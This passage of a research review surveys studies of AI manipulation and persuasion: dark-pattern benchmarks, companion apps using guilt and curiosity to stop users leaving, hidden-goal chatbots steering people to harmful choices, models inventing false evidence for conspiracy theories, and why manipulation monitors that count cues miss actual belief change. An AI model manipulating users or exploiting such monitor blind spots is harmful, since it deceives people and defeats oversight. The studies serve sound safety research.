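The researchers wrote example prompts designed to provoke each behaviour, had language models write more in the same style, and checked the results, ending up with 660 prompts. They gave each prompt to 14 models from 2024 or earlier and collected one reply from each, making 9,240 short conversations. Three of the 14 models also judged whether each reply showed the dark pattern its prompt was meant to provoke. In one example, a user says that the chatbot seems friendly and asks whether it could talk every day. The reply counts as user retention if the chatbot says it would be delighted to, but not if it says that an AI model's role isn't to form ongoing relationships.

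On average, the judges found the dark pattern in 48% of conversations, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, followed by user retention at 77%. Sycophancy was the least common, at 13%, far below the 50% to 70% that Chandra and colleagues cited for real models. The difference shows how much such figures depend on the definition and the prompts.

*DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, extended the test to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and to nearly 40 models, mostly from 2025. It added four categories, including "asymmetry abuse" (exploiting a user's admitted lack of knowledge) and "substantive evasion" (avoiding a difficult question while appearing to answer it). The other two, misleading arguments and false signs of authority, apply only to the reasoning that some models write out. Three language models again acted as judges, deciding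 by majority vote, and human experts checked about 23% of the data. The average rate of dark patterns was 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English. User retention was again very common, at 72.4% and 75.2%.

Meta's Llama 3 70B appears in both tests, and its average fell from 61% to about 30% in English. Its rate of anthropomorphisation fell from 60% to zero. Much of the difference between the tests therefore seems to come from the prompts, the categories and the judges, so it isn't good evidence that chatbots had become much less manipulative. Neither average measures how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke them. The judges may also be biased. Kran and colleagues found that Google's Gemini model was more lenient than the other two judges about brand bias in Gemini models.

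These benchmarks are useful for comparing models under the same conditions and for giving developers early warning of behaviour they may want to remove. That warning is more valuable now that EU law bans some manipulative AI. But the benchmarks measure how often a model produces manipulative cues (propensity), not how much people's beliefs or behaviour change in response (efficacy). No users took part in either test. The friendly reply about talking every day might bring a lonely person back each evening, or it might make no difference to someone who would have come back anyway.

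### When a chatbot won't say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined both the replies and their effects. AI companions are chatbots that companies market as friends, partners or sources of emotional support. Some users say goodbye before they leave, as they would to a person. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was above half among some of the longest conversations. When a user says goodbye, the company learns that they are about to leave while it still has time to respond.

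To see how the apps responded when a user said goodbye, the researchers held 200 conversations with each of six popular apps, using the language model GPT-4o to play the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers independently classified the app's response. Five of the apps used emotional manipulation in an average of 37.4% of responses, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship with the user.

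So far, this resembles DarkBench with human judges. To test whether the tactics worked, the researchers then had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six fixed replies, chosen at random, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies or, for the control group, a more neutral goodbye. They then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

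| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
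| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye. The most effective, hinting at one more thing to say, was also among the least alarming to read. It kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average, and those who read it were no more inclined to abandon the app or criticise the company to others than those who read a neutral goodbye. They did rate it as more manipulative, so it seems that people can recognise a tactic without minding it much. An overseer who ranked the replies by how bad they sounded would probably put the reply with the grabbed arm at the top, and would misjudge which one had the largest effect on behaviour.

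The comparison may exaggerate the effect of manipulation, however, because an ordinary goodbye ends the conversation, while a promise of one more thing leaves the user waiting for it. Almost any reply that invited an answer, such as a friendly question about plans for the evening, might have kept people longer than "goodbye and take care", but the experiment didn't test one. The effect was also a minute or so in a single paid session, which doesn't show whether people would use an app more over weeks.

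### Which feelings kept people there

De Freitas and colleagues also tried to find out why the tactics worked. After the chat, people rated how curious, angry, guilty and pleased they had felt just after Jessie's reply. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each tactic's effect each feeling could statistically account for. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of promising one more thing. Anger accounted for part of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not for the extra time, which fits people sending a quick, irritated reply before leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

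A second experiment with 1,160 people supported the result for curiosity. The promise of one more thing raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but did not change expected enjoyment. It also worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

Mediation analysis is weaker evidence than random assignment. The researchers randomised the replies but not the feelings, which people rated only after deciding whether to stay. Someone who had spent two minutes finding out what Jessie wanted to say might well remember having been curious. The result for guilt may also not apply to regular users, because these participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, whereas regular users have had months to become attached to a companion.

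The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept typing after Jessie's reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it, for example reassuring Jessie or offering to talk later. Many of the extra messages therefore came from people who were still trying to go. A company that counted messages as a sign of satisfaction would have badly misread these conversations, although in this case reading the transcripts would have corrected the mistake.

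### The Amazon Prime case

The apps' owners could measure all this on a much larger scale, because they know how long every user stays and whether they come back. Such records can also become evidence in court. In June 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership for fast delivery and video. The FTC accused the company of signing people up without their clear consent and deliberately making it difficult to cancel. Amazon called the online cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. According to the complaint, it took at least six clicks over four pages with fifteen options.

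US law requires online sellers to disclose a subscription's terms before they collect payment details. In September 2025, a judge ruled that Amazon had broken this rule by collecting them first. The FTC could prove this part of its case from the order of the pages, without showing that the pages had misled anyone.

The FTC also used Amazon's internal documents to argue that the designs had harmed customers. In them, employees discussed people joining Prime without meaning to, and one called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". The FTC also alleged that managers had slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier, because the changes would have hurt profits. If so, Amazon had good reason to think that its screens were keeping people who wanted to leave, while an outsider looking at the same screens could only have suspected it.

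Amazon settled a few days into the trial for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, and admitted no wrongdoing. The court therefore never decided how many people had joined or stayed against their wishes. As a rough substitute, the settlement gave automatic refunds to people who had joined through certain sign-up pages and then used Prime's benefits no more than three times in a year. That would include some people who had joined on purpose and forgotten about it, and miss anyone who had joined by accident but then used the free delivery often.

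## Experiments that compare the transcript with the change in the person

Amazon could compare its web pages with what customers did next because it kept records of both. Researchers who want to know how much they can learn about a chatbot's effects from its transcripts likewise need both the full conversation and a separate measurement of the person who took part. They can then check whether the conversations that look most manipulative change people most.

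Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often a model produced manipulative cues and how effectively it changed people. If the two were closely correlated, a developer could count cues before releasing a model and skip the expensive experiments with people.

### More manipulative cues, much the same effect

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy (such as letting police use live facial recognition), an imaginary investment in a safe fund and a risky one, or the choice between two supplements. They rated their opinion from 0 to 100, chatted with the model for at least five exchanges (or, in the control group, read cards), and then rated their opinion again. Afterwards they could act on it. In the policy studies, for example, they could sign a petition and donate part of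 a small bonus to a campaign group. The petition and the group were fictitious, but participants didn't learn that until the end.

The model worked under one of two sets of instructions. Both gave it a hidden goal, such as winning the person over to the policy. One also told it to use particular manipulative cues. The other didn't, and told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. A second language model then checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency, and "othering and maligning", which means blaming or disparaging a group of people. These are the results for public policy, with the last four rows worked out from the published counts:

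| | Told to use manipulative cues | Given only the hidden goal | Read cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a manipulative cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Changed sides, among people who began on the other side | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Moved at least halfway to full agreement, among everyone else | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

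The chatbot had significantly more effect than the cards on every outcome except donations. But the two sets of instructions produced no statistically significant differences in outcome, even though one led to more than three times as many replies with manipulative cues. An overseer who compared the two versions by counting cues would have expected a much bigger difference in outcomes.

The extra cues may still have had some effect, because the margin of error around the 3-point difference among people who began on the other side runs from about −3 to 10 points. But the version with only a hidden goal persuaded 46% of these people, compared with 31% for the cards, so most of the effect didn't depend on the extra cues.

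The result may also be specific to public policy. In the health studies, 55% of people who initially preferred the other supplement switched when the model had instructions to use manipulative cues, compared with 41% when it had only the hidden goal. In finance, the manipulative instructions strengthened more people's existing preferences (49% compared with 42%). It is unclear whether the cues caused these differences, because the researchers didn't count cues in these two areas. They had validated the language model that counted them only on policy conversations. Only one set of instructions forbade inventing facts, and a made-up claim about a supplement could be persuasive without any of the eight cues.

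In the health studies, the cards strengthened the existing preferences of 58% of people, compared with 50% for the chatbot that had only the hidden goal. Participants found the chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable about health, while the cards were made to look like reviews from focus groups, which people may have trusted. Someone who read the transcripts of the chatbot promoting a supplement couldn't have known that a few cards would strengthen people's preferences more often.

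Efficacy figures may not carry over between countries. People in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons of how often they changed their beliefs or acted on them. But these comparisons pool the chatbot users with the card readers, so they don't show that the chatbot's own effect differed between countries.

### Which cues went with more change

Akbulut and colleagues also compared policy conversations that contained a particular cue with those that didn't. People tended to move less toward the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. A total count of cues would therefore combine cues linked to less movement with cues linked to more, and fear and guilt were two of the three most common cues.

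These correlations are weak evidence of how each cue affects people. The researchers tested several cues against four outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the correlations may be due to chance. The chatbot's replies also depended on what the person said. If it appealed to fear whenever someone argued back, fear appeals would be correlated with less change even if they worked, because stubborn people would receive more of them.

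The count of cues is also uncertain, because the language model that made it labelled 95% of clear examples correctly but agreed with human raters on only 57% of difficult ones. Propensity also depends on the user. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated ones, the share of replies with a cue rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under the manipulative instructions, and from 8.8% to 22.3% under the others. A developer who tests a model only on simulated users may therefore misjudge how it will talk to real ones.

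### A hidden goal with and without a list of tactics

An earlier and much smaller experiment also found that adding manipulative tactics made little difference. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine someone who wanted to buy something, such as a fitness tracker, or who had an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each participant worked through three such cases, each with one good option and three harmful ones, such as a tracker that was cheap to buy but needed a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

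One version of the chatbot tried to help. A second had a hidden goal. Its instructions awarded it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option, and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of eleven manipulative tactics from psychology.

| | Helpful | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28% | 61% | 60% |
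| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Purchases: mentioned signs of influence | 0% | 13% | 29% |
| Emotional problems: mentioned signs of influence | 3% | 8% | 10% |

The hidden goal had a large effect, and adding the list of tactics made no measurable difference. More people mentioned suspicions about the chatbot when it had the list (29%, compared with 13% without it), but the difference isn't statistically significant. The researchers hadn't asked directly about ulterior motives, so more people may have had suspicions than mentioned them.

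Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to do harm without sophisticated tactics. This is a little too strong, because the second chatbot was also told to think about the person's vulnerabilities and choose a strategy, so it may have come up with many of the same tactics by itself. With about 38 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of ten points or more between the two manipulative versions. The participants were also not spending their own money.

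The third chatbot used mostly pleasant tactics. The most common was getting people to picture how happy an option would make them, which appeared in 30% of its replies about purchases and 46% of those about emotional problems. Appeals to guilt appeared in 2% and 5%, and false urgency in 3% or fewer. A monitor that checked mainly for guilt and urgency would have passed most of these replies. It would also have had trouble with the chatbot that tried to help, since people who used it still switched to a harmful purchase 28% of the time.

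### Testing manipulation detectors

A monitor has to judge one conversation at a time, so the most relevant comparison is between individual transcripts and individual people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using PUPPET, a dataset of 1,035 conversations. Each participant chose an everyday question and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For example, the question might be whether to start investing, and the statement might be that investing more money is generally a good idea even when the risk is high. Participants then discussed their question with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges and rated the statement again.

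In four of the study's six versions, the chatbot had a hidden goal that was either harmful or beneficial to the user. Before each reply, it received three manipulative tactics and could use one or none. In the other two versions, it gave balanced advice. Ratings changed by an average of about 16 points, up or down. When the chatbot pushed a harmful belief, the odds of someone moving towards that belief roughly doubled.

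Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, which gave nine scores. Eight of them had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief shift, which is indistinguishable from zero. The ninth, which rated how persuasive the chatbot had been overall from 1 to 5 rather than counting manipulative cues, had a correlation of 0.137. The same method also checked whether the chatbot had used any unethical strategy, and that check had a correlation of −0.02.

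Trained human readers could see quite well what the chatbot was trying to do. In a small sample of conversations, they rated how strongly it pursued a hidden goal, and gave an average of 4.5 out of 5 when it had one and 1.4 when it didn't. But the strength of an attempt at manipulation is a poor guide to how much a particular person will change.

The test was in some ways unfair to the detectors. Two of the methods came from research on film dialogue and courtroom transcripts, and none of the detectors was built to predict belief change. The size of the shift is also an awkward target because it doesn't distinguish people who moved toward the chatbot's view from people who moved away from it, and it includes random variation in their ratings. But when Shen and colleagues accounted for the direction of the shift, the correlation for the persuasiveness rating fell to 0.095.

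### Predicting the shift directly

Shen and colleagues also used four language models to predict how much each person's rating would change. Each model received the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating, and estimated the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. The root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large misses, was 20 to 22 points on the 100-point scale. Adding details such as the person's age and personality made little difference.

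Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 conversations, and a human reviews the 100 with the highest scores to find the 100 people whose beliefs moved most. Picking conversations at random would find about 10 of them. If scores and belief shifts both follow a bell curve, a monitor whose scores have a correlation of 0.14 with the shifts would find about 15, and one with a correlation of 0.46 would find about 30. The better monitor would help an overseer decide which conversations to read first, but it would miss about 70 of the 100 people, so it couldn't show that any particular user had been unaffected.

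The typical errors are less encouraging than the correlations. Actual shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so ignoring the conversations and predicting the average shift every time would have given that same typical error, which is barely worse than the models'.

Some of the models' success may have come from information other than the chatbot's messages. A person who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95, so the first rating alone helps predict the shift. Shen and colleagues don't report how accurate predictions from the first rating alone would have been. The transcript also includes the user's messages. If a user types "OK, you've convinced me", a model can predict a large shift even if it can't judge how persuasive the chatbot's messages were.

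An overseer might care more about a model's average effect on users than about its effect on each one. Averaging over many conversations removes most random error but not systematic error. GPT-4o's predictions were 1.3 points too low on average, and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 were 2.8 points too high. These errors matter because the average shift was only about 3 points, judging by the effect size that Shen and colleagues report. DeepSeek's predictions had almost no bias, but an overseer would need measurements from real people to know which model to trust.

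### How noisy ratings limit any predictor

Better models can improve on these results only up to a point, because people's ratings are noisy. Someone who rates the same statement twice, with nothing in between, might say 60 the first time and 70 the second, and no monitor could predict that from a transcript. This limits the correlation that any predictor can reach, even one that knows exactly how much each person's belief really changed:

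highest possible correlation = √(variance of true shifts / variance of measured shifts)

The measured shifts in PUPPET have a standard deviation of about 22 points, and so a variance of about 22² = 484. If each rating varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the two ratings contribute 2 × 10² = 200 to that variance. This leaves 284 for true shifts and gives a ceiling of √(284/484), or about 0.77. If the standard deviation for each rating is 14 points instead, the ceiling is only 0.44, which the models have already reached. To find out which figure is closer, researchers would need to measure how much ratings vary in people who haven't discussed the statement, and Shen and colleagues had no such group.

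People also differ in ways that a transcript may not show. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 try to persuade people and asked them for a new rating after each of its messages. About half of the people they analysed barely changed their ratings, ending 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average. The others ended 44 points closer, usually after a big early jump and a partial drift back. A single rating at the end would not have shown the jump.

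In a separate test, Moore and colleagues compared people who had started with similar beliefs on one topic and talked to the same model. Using one person's results to predict another's gave an average error of about 15 points. Three computer simulations of a person had similar errors, of 14 to 15 points. This is a pilot result, because the test involved only 76 people and grouped their beliefs roughly into low, middle and high. But it suggests that much of the difference between people's results is unrelated to their starting beliefs, and perhaps largely unrelated to anything else an overseer would know about them.

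Human reviewers wouldn't necessarily do better than models. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that when people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, any two of them agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model agreed with the majority 72% of the time. The study collected opinions about persuasiveness and didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, but a reviewer reading a transcript can also only give an opinion.

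### Whether newer models read transcripts better

The judges and predictors in the PUPPET study were all older models, including GPT-4o from 2024. Today's models could well predict belief shifts better, at least if the ceiling isn't as low as 0.44. Newer research gives less reason to expect much from labelling tactics. Moore and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate how far each persuasive message relied on logic, emotion or authority. Among 32 people, appeals to authority were associated with slightly less change, while logic and emotion had no clear association with it. They found the same pattern in 750 debates from an earlier study. Like the correlations for fear and guilt, this pattern could partly reflect how the persuader responded to resistance.

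Newer studies also point to mistakes that models make about people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used discussions from an online forum where people mark the replies that changed their view. Models and people responded to the same strongest cues, but the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A monitor with this bias would tend to overestimate the effect of messages that cite experts. In the study by Moore and colleagues, such appeals were associated with less change.

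Some developers use a language model to play the user so they can test a chatbot's persuasiveness without recruiting anyone. Moore and colleagues tried a deliberately bad persuader that just repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". Ordinary language models playing the user changed their ratings more for this persuader than for GPT-5. With one type of simulated user, it ranked first out of six persuaders, ahead of several leading models from 2026. The researchers didn't test it on real people, but it probably wouldn't have done so well with them. A developer who relied on these simulated users could therefore misjudge which chatbots are most persuasive.

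Transcripts do carry some information about effects, since models that read them predicted belief shifts better than chance. Little of that information seems to be in the number of manipulative cues. The detectors' scores were almost unrelated to how far people moved, and in the policy studies, more than tripling the number of cues made no clear difference to the outcome. The predictors and detectors aren't fully comparable, because only the predictors also saw the first rating. Still, an overseer who can't run an experiment would probably do better to ask a model how far the user's belief is likely to have moved than to count cues, provided someone regularly checks the answers against measurements of real people.

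## Experiments that test which part of an AI's message persuades

The health shop could test whether the remark about a big week at work led users to buy supplement A by having its chatbot leave the remark out for a random half of them. If 2 percentage points fewer of that half bought A, the remark would have raised the share of users buying A by about 2 points. Researchers use much the same method to study why AI changes minds. They add or remove one part of the AI's message at a time, randomly assign people to the versions, and compare how much each group's views change.

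Looking for common features in transcripts of successful conversations can mislead researchers, although it is cheaper than running an experiment. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had a language model rate 4,790 political conversations for ten strategies. People's views shifted most when the chatbot suggested an action, such as phoning a state representative, and less when it argued with them. As with the appeals to fear and guilt that Akbulut and colleagues counted, the chatbot may have been responding to how receptive each person was, so Chen and colleagues treat these results as correlations. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning each person a version before they type anything.

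### Four ways to make a model more persuasive

The largest experiments of this kind are by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which *Science* published in 2025. They involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They tested four ways of increasing the effect:

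| Change to the model | Average gain | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.3 points | 7.3 points |
| The same method (commercial models) | 0.6 points | 9.8 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points | 8.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing in the initial training | 1.6 points | – |
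| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 points | 8.5 points |

The first method is a form of post-training, meaning any training after a model's initial training on text. Post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. Developers' ordinary post-training also affected persuasiveness. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect to gain from a hundredfold increase in computing.

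The researchers tested eight prompts, each with a different strategy. Asking the AI for facts and evidence worked best. Asking it to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well, and some of the psychological strategies did worse than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

The researchers then counted 466,769 factual claims in the conversations. Prompts that produced more claims also persuaded people more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Across all the versions they tested, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

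The researchers randomised the prompts and not the claims, so that result doesn't prove that the number of claims causes persuasion. A model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or make more relevant arguments. Simply adding facts doesn't seem to be enough to make a model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues gave the same information prompt to seven newer models, in two experiments with 19,145 people, and found no overall benefit. The prompt seemed to help Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with OpenAI's GPT-5 the share of people who took the chatbot's side rose by only 11 percentage points, compared with 20 for a plain prompt.

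### Slowing the AI down

The experiments in which AI outperformed expert persuaders included a more direct test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, while the AI systems moved them by about 14.

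Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. People also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much.

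This is good evidence that the AI won because of how much it could write in the time available. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims mattered, because the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together. The coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, judging by the reported increase of 1.6, or 54%. If only the number of claims mattered, the slowed-down AI, which made 12, should have beaten them.

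Even if it is the claims in a message that persuade people, the reason is unclear. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possibilities. Each claim may add a little persuasive effect, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. An overseer would probably worry most about the last, because people would be responding to the amount of evidence without weighing it.

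The same study tested whether AI could raise more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity. People could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7. The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, but they didn't test a version without this instruction, so the experiment doesn't show why the AI raised more. Afterwards, people rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques they were asked about, but those who felt persuaded may just have given high ratings to everything.

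### Taking the facts out

The clearest tests of individual parts of a message come from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it using evidence that addressed their own reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. According to the paper, influential psychological theories imply that counterevidence should have almost no effect, because believers at some level want to believe.

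The conversations had many features that might explain this. The AI was polite, seemed neutral, wrote at length and answered each objection. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed these features one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
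| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented to people as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the original. But most versions were tested on only about 130 people, and the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points. Telling people about the AI's aim could therefore have weakened the effect by a few points without the researchers detecting it.

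In the last version, the model replaced the facts with stories, metaphors and appeals to consider the harm that conspiracy theories do. The experiment therefore compared evidence with these alternatives, and found that evidence worked better. Chen and colleagues also object that, in experiments of this type, forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation generally. The version told only to inform helps to answer this objection, because supplying relevant facts and counterarguments was enough for it to match the original without any instruction to persuade.

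The result for the version with short replies doesn't fit well with the idea that more claims persuade more. That version made about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. At 0.3 points per claim, the effect should have shrunk by about 2.6 points, but if anything it grew. The rate comes from political issues, and may not apply to someone who has a few specific reasons for believing that the moon landing was faked. That person may need a good answer to those reasons more than a long list of other facts. Together, the experiments make a strong case that evidence and argument cause much of the persuasion, but a weaker case that the number of claims does.

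People's trust in AI explains only a little of the effect. Those who trusted AI more changed their views more, but in data pooled from three experiments, even people with fairly low trust shifted 10.7 points more than a control group. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes another study in which the conversations worked whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI.

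### Whether the facts have to be true

More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 81% of claims were accurate overall. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers estimated that a model with every advantage they had tested would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

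The false claims may be a by-product of trying to say more. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims persuade.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the question where lies should help most. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for it or against it. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

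| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate information | 4.6 | 11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI could promote a theory about as well as it could debunk one. People also thought the AI that promoted theories made stronger arguments and gave them more new information. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

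The instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief by nearly two-thirds, partly because the model declined to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations and sometimes ended up arguing against it. But even when it followed its instructions, it was only 64% as persuasive as the standard version. So false claims seem to make a model more persuasive when the conclusion is false, presumably because there is less true evidence to use. The remaining effect shows that a model can also mislead people with mostly accurate facts, as the truthful but selective chatbot did in Chandra and colleagues' simulation.

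A fourth experiment tested newer models from four companies and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and people who talked to it came to believe them less. The other three all increased belief:

| Model | Rise in belief | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 89% |

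An overseer who used the three models' shares of false claims to rank their persuasiveness would have gotten the order exactly backwards. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

People in these conversations can't be relied on to notice inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments against expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that it had lied or made things up.

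### Tailoring and knowing the listener

The gain of 0.4 points from information about the user suggests that personalization, a common fear about AI, has so far added little to its persuasiveness. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one about immigration and the other about teachers' political views in the classroom. Participants were randomly assigned to a generic message from GPT-4, a message tailored to their characteristics and beliefs, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the AI encouraged them to find their own reasons to change. The researchers expected each of these to persuade more than the one before, but all four moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear differences between them. The experiments could detect differences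 of about 2 points, so they would have missed a gain as small as 0.4.

The evidence on conversation is more mixed. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. In a second experiment for *Just the Facts*, with 903 people, a single message tailored to the person's belief had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. A conversation may help mainly because it lets the AI make more arguments and learn which ones are relevant. If so, one well-tailored message could have most of the same effect.

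*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model needs to work out what its listener knows and wants in order to persuade them. In the paper's game, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all of the proposals' effects, but the listener knows only some. To win, the persuader has to reveal certain facts and keep quiet about others. In one version the persuader can see what the listener knows and values, and in the other the persuader has to ask.

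The first listener was a simple program that always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values. When persuaders had to ask what the listener knew and valued, people won 29% of games and OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, won 6%, no better than chance. The model asked fewer questions than people and revealed about twice as many facts. When persuaders could see what the listener knew and valued, o3 won 65% of games and people won 22%.

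The researchers then replaced the program with people who followed their own values. In the games where the persuader had to ask questions, o3 won 43%, compared with 37% for human persuaders. It revealed about as many facts per game as before but asked less than one question per game on average, down from almost five against the program. The win rates come from only 23 games for o3 and 57 for human persuaders, so they don't show that o3 was better. But the results suggest that people respond to a large amount of information that would fail to persuade a strictly logical listener.

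Newer models may be better at working out what a listener thinks. The result still matters for oversight, because a monitor could look for signs that the AI planned its messages around what the user was thinking and find none, even though the conversation changed the user's choice.

### What this leaves for hidden levers

These experiments are evidence against the more dramatic version of the air conditioner argument. Much of the effect they measured comes from factual claims and reasons, which any reader of a transcript can see. It takes no unknown law of psychology to explain why hearing several good arguments for a policy makes a person like it more.

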